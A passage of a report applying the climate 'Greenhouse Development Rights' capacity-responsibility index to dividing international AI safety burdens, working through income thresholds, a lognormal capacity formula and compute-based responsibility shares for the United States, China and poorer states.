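# What the United States, China and poorer states would owe under a capacity-responsibility index for AI

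## How a capacity-responsibility index assigns shares

A capacity-responsibility index is a formula that gives each state a percentage share of a common burden. It combines the income that a state's residents have to spare with the amount that the state has contributed to the problem. Climate researchers devised the index in 2007 to divide the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. States face the same question of who owes how much when they consider paying jointly for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, or jointly limiting the computing power that developers use to train the most capable AI models.

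Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007) introduced the index in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* as part of their Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which was meant to pay for an emergency climate programme without charging people who are still poor. They reasoned that emissions have to fall in poor countries too, but that governments there will not accept cuts that hold back development. So they assigned the obligation to individuals first. Only people above a certain income owe anything, whether they live in a rich or a poor country, and a state's share is the sum of what those residents owe.

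### Threshold, capacity and responsibility

The development threshold is the yearly income per person below which income does not count towards a country's capacity. Baer and colleagues set it at $9,000 at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. They started from a global poverty line of about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year, the income at which malnutrition, high infant mortality and poor schooling become uncommon, and raised it by 50%. The threshold was slightly above the world's average income at the time (about $8,500) and far above the median (about $3,500). They conceded that income is a blunt measure of development because it leaves out health, security and political freedom. They kept it because it correlates closely with infant mortality, life expectancy and schooling in low- and middle-income countries, and because it also indicates who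 can pay.

Capacity is the income of a country's residents above the threshold, summed over all of them:

capacity = sum, over all residents, of (income − threshold), counting zero for anyone below the threshold

With a threshold of $9,000, a person who earns $15,000 adds $6,000 to the national total, while a person who earns $4,000 adds nothing and does not reduce what others add. The total therefore depends on a country's inequality as well as its wealth. Baer and colleagues illustrated this with two invented countries, each with one million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns exactly $5,000, so capacity is zero. In Unfairland 98% of people earn $3,000 and the other 2% earn $103,000, so capacity is $1.88 billion.

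No country publishes the income of every resident, so each country's income distribution was estimated from its average income and its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). In the 2005 estimates, 90.5% of Americans had incomes above the threshold, compared with 23.2% of people in China and 3.8% in India. Capacity was 79% of national income in the United States, 24.3% in China and 3.4% in India.

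Responsibility is a state's measured contribution to the problem, counted from a start date. For the climate, Baer and colleagues counted carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, arguing that earlier emitters had mostly acted in ignorance. They excluded "survival emissions", which come from consumption below the threshold. To estimate these, they assumed that people's emissions are proportional to their incomes within each country.

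Assuming that every dollar of income in a country goes with the same quantity of emissions, the country's responsibility is its capacity multiplied by its emissions per dollar. Countries' shares of capacity and responsibility therefore differ only because some economies emit more carbon per dollar than others. In the 2005 figures, the two shares were mostly close. The United States had 31.8% of world capacity and 37.0% of world responsibility, and China had 7.1% and 6.6%. Russia was an exception, with 1.5% and 4.3%.

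### Two ways of combining them

The weight settles how much each measure counts. It is the fraction of the index that rests on capacity, and the remainder rests on responsibility. Baer and colleagues combined the two in 2007 by multiplying them:

index = R^a × C^b, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6

Here R is responsibility and C is capacity. The exponents add up to 1, so a country whose responsibility and capacity both rise by 10% sees its index rise by 10%. A country's share is its index divided by the sum of all countries' indices. Capacity has the larger exponent, which reflects a judgement that it is less fair to raise the share of a poor country with high emissions than that of a rich country with low emissions.

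The product did not last long. In the revised second edition of November 2008, Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, replaced it with a weighted average:

share = w × (share of world capacity) + (1 − w) × (share of world responsibility), with w = 0.5

They also lowered the threshold from 150% to 125% of the poverty line, or $7,500, after further research on China and India suggested that people there begin to have some discretionary income at about that level. They explained that the average was simpler and gave more reasonable results for outlier countries, though it changed little for most countries.

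Three invented countries illustrate where the two formulas give different results. The example uses a threshold of $10,000 to keep the sums easy. Aldia has 10 million people, who all earn $45,000. Borvia has 40 million, of whom 30 million earn $6,000 and 10 million earn $22,000. Cestia has 50 million, of whom 47 million earn $3,000 and 3 million earn $20,000.

The index first calculates capacity. Each Aldian has $35,000 above the threshold, for a total of $350 billion. In Borvia only the 10 million better-off people count, with $12,000 each, or $120 billion. The average Borvian earns exactly $10,000, so a calculation from averages would have put the country's capacity at zero. Cestia's 3 million have $10,000 each, or $30 billion. The world total is $500 billion, and the three countries' shares are 70%, 24% and 6%.

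For responsibility, suppose that Aldia has contributed 60 units to the problem, Borvia 40 and Cestia none. The shares are 60%, 40% and 0%.

The product for Aldia is 60^0.4 × 70^0.6 = 65.8. For Borvia, it is 40^0.4 × 24^0.6 = 29.4. For Cestia, it is 0^0.4 × 6^0.6 = 0, because the first factor is zero. The products add up to 95.3, not 100, so the last step divides each of them by 95.3.

The average needs no such correction. With equal weights, Aldia's share is half of 70 plus half of 60, or 65, and the other shares are calculated the same way.

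| | Aldia | Borvia | Cestia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Share of responsibility | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Product, 0.6 on capacity and 0.4 on responsibility | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Average, 0.6 on capacity and 0.4 on responsibility | 66.0% | 30.4% | 3.6% |
| Average, equal weights | 65.0% | 32.0% | 3.0% |

The middle rows use the same weights, so they differ only because of the formula. Cestia's 3 million comfortable residents owe nothing under the product because their country has contributed nothing, but they owe something under the average because they can pay. Which result seems fairer depends on whether one thinks ability to pay is a sufficient reason by itself to charge a country. A strict believer in "the polluter pays" will object to charging Cestia at all.

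If the index multiplies capacity by responsibility, a zero for either gives a zero share. This hardly matters for the climate, since on the 2007 assumptions anybody with income above the threshold also has emissions above it. It does matter for AI, because a country can have many wealthy residents but no large AI data centres, and those residents would then owe nothing.

### The published climate shares

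Using 2005 data, Baer and colleagues calculated shares of 34.3% for the United States, 7.0% for China, 0.3% for India and 0.0% for the least developed countries, a United Nations category. The US share comes from multiplying 37.0^0.4 by 31.8^0.6, which gives 33.8, and dividing the result by the sum for all countries, about 98.5 on the same scale.

India had 17.0% of the world's people at the time, and the least developed countries 8.3%. Their tiny shares follow almost entirely from the threshold. The least developed countries' share is zero only after rounding. If the climate programme had cost 1% of world income, or $617 billion a year, they would together have owed $0.2 billion, India $2.1 billion, China $43 billion and the United States $212 billion. Divided among only the residents with incomes above the threshold, those amounts come to $780 a person in the United States, $142 in China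 and $51 in India.

The second edition projected shares forward instead of fixing them at one date, because countries grow at different speeds. The table compares the two editions.

| Share of the burden | 2005 data (first edition) | 2010 (second edition) | 2020 (second edition) | 2030 (second edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.3% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| European Union | 26.6% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 19.6% |
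| China | 7.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| India | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Least developed countries | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

China's share nearly triples in twenty years, to 15.3% in the second edition's text and 15.2% in a table, because economic growth lifts more of its people over the threshold. Between the editions, China's share dropped from 7.0% to 5.5%, although the lower threshold should have raised it. It dropped because the World Bank had revised its price comparisons and found that earlier estimates of developing economies were far too high. The first edition had put China's average income in 2005 at $6,920, while the second expected only $5,899 for 2010. The new price statistics outweighed a deliberate change to the formula, which is a reason to treat any share of this kind as accurate to within a few points at best.

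In Baer and colleagues' 2007 sensitivity tests, the threshold affected the shares much more than the weights did. Raising the threshold from $6,000 to $12,000 increased the American share from 31.1% to 37.2%, and reduced China's from 9.0% to 5.6% and India's from 0.8% to 0.2%. Lowering the capacity weight from 0.8 to 0.4 changed the American share by only 2.3 percentage points and China's by 0.2. The weights should have little effect when a country's capacity and responsibility are nearly the same size, but there is no reason to expect this for AI, where the United States holds a far larger share of the world's computing power than of its income.

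### From a share to an obligation

A state's percentage share creates no obligation until someone sets the total. In the second edition, Baer and colleagues worked out two ways to set it, one of which is a common fund. If the world needed a trillion dollars for the climate in 2020, the United States would pay about $290 billion, the European Union $230 billion, China $100 billion and India $12 billion.

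The other way divides the required reductions among countries. One first estimates how far world emissions must fall below their expected path, then assigns each country its percentage of that gap and subtracts that amount from the country's expected emissions. For the United States in 2020, this meant cuts of about 1,080 million tonnes of carbon, against expected emissions of 1,640 million. By 2030, the obligations of wealthy, high-emitting countries would typically exceed their total domestic emissions, so they could meet them only by paying for cuts elsewhere, as the framework intends. It is harder to say whether anything comparable makes sense for limits on computing power, since a state cannot reduce the number of models it trains below zero.

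The framework's successor, the Climate Equity Reference Project, computes shares from definitions and weights that users choose. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, last updated in March 2025, asks for a weight, a start date and a degree of progressivity, meaning how much more heavily high incomes count than modest ones. It offers no single correct answer. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth and the Jubilee South Asia Pacific Movement on Debt and Development built a map using what Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) described as a "high equity" profile. The profile had equal weights, a start date of 1850 and a $50,000 "luxury threshold" among its progressive settings. The original proposal's $7,500 threshold is still the framework's default, in 2010 dollars, according to fair-shares' *Parameter Effects Reference*, the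 manual of a current software tool for allocating carbon budgets.

### What exists for AI

The same arithmetic can be applied to AI by keeping the measure of capacity and replacing emissions with a measure of contribution to AI. Writers on AI governance have so far borrowed the United Nations climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but not the arithmetic. Under that principle, all states share the duty to act, but not equally, because they differ in how much they have contributed to the problem and in what they can afford.

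The fullest statement comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a project led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Their group complains that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over the rules. It recommends sharing responsibility according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", with the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. It cites the climate principle and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents.

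The recommendation does not specify how to measure development level, technological capacity or governance foundation, and it calculates no share for any state. These criteria also differ from those of the climate index. Development level corresponds roughly to capacity, but technological capacity and governance foundation describe what a state can do now, and none of the three measures what a state has contributed to the problem. A rich country with good regulators and no AI industry could rank high on development level and governance foundation.

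Other proposals are further from an index. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) uses the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a major example of how international law can fit duties to a state's means. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests a market in permits for frontier AI, modelled on Europe's carbon market, with auction revenue going to AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies. This would also send money to poorer states, but whoever bought the permits would pay for it, regardless of their country's income.

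No published index that divides AI burdens between states by capacity and responsibility appears to exist. The AI shares in the sections that follow are therefore original calculations from published data. No government or institution has adopted them, and they carry no more authority than the choices behind them. Those choices form a base case, the one set from which every later variation departs:

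- Capacity rests on the latest income data at PPP. Only income above the development threshold counts, after an adjustment of the threshold for price rises.
- Responsibility is a state's share of the world's AI compute since 2022, the start date. Compute means the computing power of specialised AI chips, and a chip counts towards the country where it stands, whoever owns it. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China.
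- The two measures have equal weights, and the weighted average combines them.

The base case counts all of a country's responsibility, whereas the climate index exempts part of it. Baer and colleagues could leave out poor households' emissions because those households emit by cooking, heating and travelling. AI chips sit in data centres owned by companies and governments, and there is no obvious equivalent of emissions needed for survival. Responsibility is therefore no longer tied to capacity, and the two can differ greatly.

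The calculations cover the United States, China, the European Union as one unit, India, Nigeria, Ethiopia, the United Arab Emirates and the rest of the world. The smaller states are included to test the formula on extreme cases. In the 2007 tables, 79.1% of people in the Emirates had incomes above the threshold, compared with 0.4% of Nigerians and almost no Ethiopians. India has a very large population and a small affluent minority, so its share is especially sensitive to where the threshold is set.

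With equal weights, half of a state's compute share counts toward its index. This gives the United States 36 percentage points and China about 5, before income is added.

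## Measuring capacity from income

The other half of each state's share depends on its capacity. In 2007, Baer and colleagues estimated capacity from average incomes and Gini coefficients by assuming that incomes in every country follow a lognormal distribution, and the AI calculation makes the same assumption. In this distribution, most people earn somewhat less than the average, a few earn many times as much, and the logarithms of their incomes form a bell curve. The average and the Gini coefficient together determine the distribution.

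### The formula

Four lines turn the two numbers and the threshold into capacity per person:

s = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + G) / 2)

d1 = (ln(m / T) + s² / 2) / s

d2 = d1 − s

capacity per person = m × Φ(d1) − T × Φ(d2)

Here m is the average yearly income per person, T is the threshold, G is the Gini coefficient and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion back to x. The variable s measures the spread of incomes, which is zero if everyone earns the same and grows with inequality.

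d1 and d2 mean little by themselves, but Φ(d2) is the proportion of residents who earn more than the threshold, and Φ(d1) is the proportion of national income that those residents receive. The last line therefore takes all the income of people above the threshold and subtracts the exempt part, which is T for each of them. Multiplying by the population gives the country's capacity.

The formula reproduces the published climate figures. With the 2005 inputs for China (an average income of $6,920, a Gini coefficient of 0.449 and a threshold of $9,000), it puts 23.2% of people above the threshold and counts 24.2% of national income as capacity. The published figures are 23.2% and 24.3%. For the United States, the formula matches the published figure exactly.

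The lognormal assumption can still produce large errors. In Unfairland, an invented country where 2% of people hold all the capacity, average income is $5,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.39. True capacity is $1,880 a person, but the formula gives only about $550. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a country is but not where the inequality lies, and a lognormal curve has too few very rich people to match Unfairland. The method probably understates capacity in poor countries with a small, very wealthy elite. In rich countries the error is negligible, because almost everyone is above the threshold and capacity is close to m − T whatever the distribution.

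### The threshold in today's prices

A fixed dollar threshold loses value as prices rise. The climate framework's default of $7,500 is in 2010 dollars. Without adjustment for inflation, that sum would now buy what about $5,100 bought in 2010, and people who were meant to be exempt would start to owe something.

US inflation is the right correction, because a dollar at purchasing power parity (PPP) is by definition worth what a dollar buys in the United States. US consumer prices rose by about 48% between 2010 and 2025, which raises $7,500 to about $11,000, or $30 a day. The base case uses this threshold. The same correction raises the original $9,000, in 2005 dollars, to about $15,000.

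Neither figure keeps the threshold at the same place in the world's income distribution. In 2007 the threshold was slightly above the world's average income. The 2025 average was $25,704, according to World Report Now's *GDP per capita, PPP by country*, a compilation of World Bank data, so $11,000 is now well under half of it. If the threshold marks the income at which malnutrition and early death become rare, it should change only with prices. If it marks membership of a global middle class, as Baer and colleagues also described it, one could argue that it should rise with the world's income.

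### Incomes, populations and Gini coefficients

The calculation uses gross domestic product (GDP) per person as average income, as the 2007 calculation did. World Report Now lists $90,027 for the United States in 2025. World Bank figures cited in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* put total GDP at $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States. Dividing China's total by its population of 1,404.9 million, from Wikipedia's *List of countries and dependencies by population*, gives $29,326 per person. International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures give nearly the same totals. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the United States at 14.6% of world income and China at 19.6%, and its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world income at $210.3 trillion.

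The other countries need some adjustment.

- **India and Nigeria.** NationStat's *GDP, PPP (current international $)* gives World Bank totals for 2024 of $16.19 trillion and $2.11 trillion. Raising both by 6.3%, the growth in world income that year, brings them to 2025 and matches the IMF's rounded shares. Populations come from Worldometer's 2026 figures, less one year's growth. Nigeria's income owes something to better counting as well as growth: a recent revision that took in more of the informal and digital economy raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8%.
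- **Ethiopia.** The World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2022, PPP* (2023) lists $346.9 billion. World income grew by 20.6% from 2022 to 2025, and applying that rate gives about $3,100 a person.
- **The European Union.** The IMF reports 11.4% of world income for the euro area, or $24.0 trillion. The six member states outside it have about 90 million people. Poland, the largest, had about $51,000 a person in 2024 and Denmark had $83,218 in 2025, so the calculation assumes an average of $58,000 for the six. The Union's total is then $29.2 trillion, shared among the 451.8 million people recorded by PRIA Technologies, which maintains a copy of the CIA World Factbook.
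- **The United Arab Emirates.** World Report Now's latest figure is $79,344 a person for 2024. The population is a round 11 million.

| | Population (millions) | Average income, PPP | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 | $90,000 | 0.464 |
| China | 1,405 | $29,300 | 0.449 |
| European Union | 452 | $64,600 | 0.31 |
| India | 1,464 | $11,800 | 0.360 |
| Nigeria | 238 | $9,400 | 0.502 |
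| Ethiopia | 135 | $3,100 | 0.295 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 | $79,300 | 0.450 |
| Rest of the world | 4,186 | $21,100 | by group |

The Gini coefficients are the weakest inputs. They date from 2007 or earlier, and some are surely out of date. Baer and colleagues, who used them in 2007, warned that coefficients can change a good deal within a few years when a country's economy changes rapidly, as China's has. They also used educated guesses for some countries that lacked data. The Emirates' 0.450 looks like one, since Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Libya and Syria all have the same value. The Union's 0.31 is the population-weighted average of its members' coefficients, so it leaves out the income gaps between members.

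The coefficient has little effect on the largest shares. If China's were 0.36 instead of 0.449, its capacity would fall by about 3%. The effect is larger for Nigeria because its average income is just below the threshold, so its capacity comes entirely from people who earn more than the average. A coefficient of 0.35 instead of 0.502 would cut Nigeria's capacity by nearly 40%.

### Three countries worked in full

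For the United States, (1 + G)/2 is 0.732. That proportion of the bell curve lies below 0.619, and multiplying 0.619 by √2 gives s = 0.875. Average income is 8.18 times the threshold, and the logarithm of 8.18 is 2.102. Adding half of s squared (0.383) and dividing by s gives d1 = 2.840, and subtracting s from d1 gives d2 = 1.965. So 97.5% of Americans are above the threshold, and they receive 99.8% of the country's income. Their income comes to $89,823 per resident, and subtracting the exemption of $10,728 per resident leaves $79,095.

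| Step | United States | China | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | $90,027 | $29,326 | $3,100 |
| s | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.535 |
| ln(m/T), with T = $11,000 | 2.102 | 0.981 | −1.267 |
| d1 | 2.840 | 1.584 | −2.098 |
| d2 | 1.965 | 0.741 | −2.633 |
| Φ(d1), share of income received by people above the threshold | 99.8% | 94.3% | 1.8% |
| Φ(d2), share of people above the threshold | 97.5% | 77.1% | 0.4% |
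| m × Φ(d1) | $89,823 | $27,668 | $56 |
| T × Φ(d2) | $10,728 | $8,478 | $47 |
| Capacity per person | $79,095 | $19,190 | $9 |
| Population | 341.8 million | 1,404.9 million | 135.5 million |
| Capacity | $27.0 trillion | $27.0 trillion | $1.2 billion |

The average American has about four times the capacity of the average Chinese resident, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. The two countries' total capacities differ by less than 0.3%, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs, so the base case does not show which country has more.

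This is a large change from the 2005 data, in which China's capacity was 22% of America's. Since then, China's average income has more than quadrupled while the US average has slightly more than doubled, and the share of Chinese people above the threshold has risen from 23% to 77%.

Ethiopia's average income is less than a third of the threshold, so its capacity comes from the top 0.4% of people in the estimated distribution, who exceed the threshold by a modest amount. The income figure is from 2022, and Ethiopia may well have grown faster than the world since then, but even an average of $4,000 would raise its capacity only to about $5 billion. The section on poorer states discusses whether so small a capacity should create any debt.

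### The rest of the world

A country's share depends on the world total, so the calculation must also include an estimate for the other 4.2 billion people. It splits them into four groups and applies the formula to each, because a single average would be wrong for a population that includes both Switzerland and Burundi.

1. Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia and the other advanced economies outside the Union have about 12.4% of world income, on the IMF's shares, after removal of Czechia, Denmark and Sweden. That is about $68,000 each for 384 million people. With a Gini coefficient of 0.33, typical of these countries in the 2007 table, their capacity is $21.9 trillion.
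2. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Egypt enter one by one, with NationStat's 2024 totals raised by 6.3% and the 2007 Gini coefficients. Together they have $17.0 trillion, a third of it Russian.
3. The IMF's group of low-income developing countries, without Nigeria and Ethiopia, has 1.2 billion people with an average of about $5,500. A coefficient of 0.45 gives $0.9 trillion.
4. Everyone else, from Turkey and Iran to Pakistan and the Philippines, makes up the remainder: about 1.65 billion people with an average of $17,900. With the same coefficient, their capacity is $14.7 trillion.

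The total is $54.4 trillion. The fourth part is the roughest, because it uses one curve for countries with very different average incomes. Raising its coefficient to 0.50 to allow for this adds about $0.8 trillion, which lowers the American and Chinese shares by 0.1 percentage points each. A 10% error in the total would change each share by about 0.7 points.

### How three choices move China

China's capacity relative to that of the United States depends on how its income is converted into dollars, where the threshold is set, and what counts as income. The simplest way to compare the effects of these choices is to express China's capacity as a percentage of America's, since this requires no estimates for other countries.

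| Choice | US capacity ($ trillion) | Chinese capacity ($ trillion) | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: PPP, $11,000, GDP | 27.0 | 27.0 | 100% |
| No threshold | 30.8 | 41.2 | 134% |
| Threshold of $7,500 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 110% |
| Threshold of $15,000 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 89% |
| Threshold of $27,000, slightly above the world average | 22.1 | 14.6 | 66% |
| Market exchange rates (2026) | 28.1 | 8.9 | 32% |
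| Threshold at PPP, amounts at market rates (2026) | 27.9 | 13.5 | 48% |
| Household income only (illustration) | 19.4 | 7.2 | 37% |

Purchasing power parity (PPP) counts a haircut in Chengdu for as much as one in Chicago. Market exchange rates convert Chinese prices into dollars, so China's cheaper services count for less. According to StatisticsTimes (2026), which uses IMF projections, China's economy in 2026 is $11.7 trillion larger than America's at PPP and $11.2 trillion smaller at market rates.

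Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives GDP at market exchange rates as $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China, or about $14,700 per Chinese resident. At these rates, only 47% of Chinese people remain above the same $11,000 threshold, and China's capacity falls to a third of America's. India's capacity falls much further, from $4.9 trillion to about $33 billion, based on the IMF's October 2026 forecast of about $2,750 a person at market rates, reported in EconoTimes' *IMF Forecast Puts Bangladesh Ahead of India in Current-Dollar GDP Per Person* (2026).

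The threshold represents a standard of living, which PPP measures better than market exchange rates do. A family in Henan with enough to eat does not become poor because the yuan is cheap. But China would have to pay at market rates if it contributed to an international fund for AI safety research or bought foreign chips for a poorer state. A compromise is to use PPP to find the share of each country's income above the threshold (65% for China and 88% for the United States) and then value that share at market rates, which leaves China with about half of America's capacity. The base case uses PPP throughout, as the climate index did, but a Chinese negotiator would have a reasonable case for the compromise.

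A lower income threshold puts China ahead of the United States in capacity. *National Fair Shares* (Athanasiou, Kartha and Baer, 2014) considers the limiting case, in which all income counts. It calls this case "No Progressivity" and uses it as the least demanding of its fairness settings. Capacity then equals GDP, and China's is a third larger than America's. China also leads if the threshold stays at $7,500 without a price adjustment. The two countries have equal capacity at a threshold of almost exactly $11,000, and the United States leads above that.

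China's share of world capacity, however, barely changes with the threshold. It is 19.6% with no threshold, 19.8% at $7,500, 19.4% at $11,000 and 18.8% at $15,000. America's share rises over the same range from 14.6% to 18.0%, 19.5% and 21.0%. A threshold removes about the same amount from each person above it, which is a large fraction of a modest income and a small fraction of a high one. China's average income is near the world's, so it loses capacity at about the same rate as the world. India's average income is far below the world's, and its share drops by nearly half, from 4.8% at $7,500 to 2.5% at $15,000.

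The lower threshold does not fully explain China's rise since 2005. With the 2007 threshold restored at today's prices (the $15,000 row), China still has 18.8% of world capacity, against 7.1% on the 2005 data.

GDP includes company profits, government spending and investment in factories and railways, which households cannot spend on themselves. Household surveys record only what people receive or consume, and their totals are usually much lower. The gap is especially large in China, where investment is an unusually high share of output.

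Suppose, for illustration, that households receive 45% of GDP in China and 75% in the United States. China's average income then falls to about $13,200, most of its people drop below the threshold, and its capacity is 37% of America's.

Household income fits the idea behind the index, which assigns obligations to individuals who can afford them. But a government can also tax company profits and steer investment, and China's government has built power plants and chip factories with income that never reached households. GDP is arguably a better guide to what a state can pay, and it is available on the same basis for every country here, so the base case uses it. This lowers the United States' final share, because GDP makes China look richer than its households are.

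### Capacity shares

The table gives the base-case results, with the 2005 shares for comparison. The European Union's share fell partly because the United Kingdom, which had 4.7% of world capacity in 2005, is no longer a member.

| | People above the threshold | Capacity per person | Capacity ($ trillion) | Share of world capacity | Share on 2005 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.5% | $79,100 | 27.0 | 19.5% | 31.8% |
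| China | 77.1% | $19,200 | 27.0 | 19.4% | 7.1% |
| European Union | 99.8% | $53,600 | 24.2 | 17.4% | 29.0% |
| India | 40.9% | $3,300 | 4.9 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Nigeria | 26.2% | $3,000 | 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Ethiopia | 0.4% | $9 | 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 97.2% | $68,400 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Rest of the world | 50% | $13,000 | 54.4 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| World | | | 138.9 | 100% | 100% |

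## Measuring responsibility from compute

Because the United States and China are level on capacity, the difference between their final shares comes almost entirely from responsibility. The climate index could measure responsibility in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI has no equivalent unit. The closest substitute is compute, which researchers have divided among countries either by where the chips are, by who owns them or by who trains models on them. The United States has more than 70% of the chips' computing power under each method. China's share ranges from just over 5% to 15%, which changes its share of the common burden by about five percentage points if capacity and responsibility are weighted equally.

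Most compute figures are in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A newer chip that does the same arithmetic two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5. Researchers can use the unit to add up chips of different makes and ages. However, the conversion uses the speed in the manufacturer's specification, and chips often run slower in practice.

### Chips by location

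In the base case, the figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the institute's work on national shares. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with figures on domestic production. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Researchers can therefore trace shipments outwards from there. They need production figures for the chips that China both makes and uses, because those never cross a border.

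Counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's responsibility under the index. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, because it relies on less powerful chips and US export controls keep out the best ones. Computing power is the better measure, since a hundred slow chips may do less than ten fast ones. The American share is also still rising, with 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 going to the United States. The section on start dates covers how this affects the shares.

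Location estimates do not show who owns a chip, who uses it or whether anyone has switched it on. Customs officials record the type, value and weight of a shipment but not its computing power, so estimating compute from their records adds further error. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 3% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, though a smaller share of today's larger stock. Whether they belong in China's share depends on whether the index treats Hong Kong as part of China and whether it counts chips in a warehouse.

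### Large clusters

Epoch AI also keeps a list of large clusters, groups of AI chips wired together to work on one task. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

The researchers build the list from company announcements, press reports and estimates of electrical power. For a one-gigawatt data centre that the Indian company Reliance plans in Gujarat, they used the power supply to estimate about 450,000 chips. In notes on other planned sites, they describe the figures as very rough. The list is useful because an entry can give a cluster's owner and users as well as its country.

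The list leaves out smaller installations and unreported clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used the same data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they cover only verified systems and little is known about China's computing infrastructure. But an undercount of Chinese clusters makes China's 15% share too low only if the count of American clusters is more complete. Some of the gap between the 15% and the 10% for chips by location may also be a real change, since the list is from May 2025 and the American share has grown since then.

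### Chips by owner

The third way to divide compute is by the nationality of the company that bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any leading American cloud company, and finds that it has fallen over time. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's compute, equal to about 5 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because smaller US cloud companies and AI developers also own chips.

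These estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on data centres. The five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, but the count leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and Huawei's early sales.

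Two larger omissions lower the figure for China. It leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls and computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But the figure may also be too high, because it relies on rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China only by that measure.

### Training compute, numbers of models and investment

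Another approach looks at the models developers have trained rather than at the chips. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in an Epoch AI database for each year of publication. Poleg assigns each model's compute to its developer's country, or divides it between countries if the developers are in more than one. In the latest figures, from August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

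Training compute is more relevant to the concern about powerful models than a count of installed chips, but the data are much worse. Developers increasingly keep their methods secret. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that at least 40% of top models give no indication of the hardware used, and that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has not documented its widely reported use of Huawei chips. Epoch AI has only limited data on training compute for closed models released since early 2025. If a developer stopped publishing, its country's measured responsibility would fall. The measure also leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and for answering users' requests.

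Counting the large models from each country requires only a rough idea of which models pass a cut-off. But it gives a company that trains ten models just above the cut-off ten times the responsibility of a company that puts the same compute into one much larger model. A count would probably raise China's share of responsibility relative to its compute, since Chinese developers have fewer chips and publish many models.

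Private investment in AI companies is another possible measure of responsibility, but a poor one. It misses government funding, which matters more in China than in the United States, and spending that large companies finance from their own profits. Such self-financed spending is most of the money. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it consumes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Revenue is no better, though it also puts the United States ahead: China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Investment and revenue reflect where investors and customers see value, rather than who creates risk.

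### Why the Chinese share runs from 5% to 15%

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner | End of 2025 | Over 71% | Just over 5% |
| Legal, home-made and smuggled chips (calculated below) | End of 2025 | | About 9% |
| Chips by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Large clusters by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Number of chips by location | 2022 to 2026 | | About 18% |

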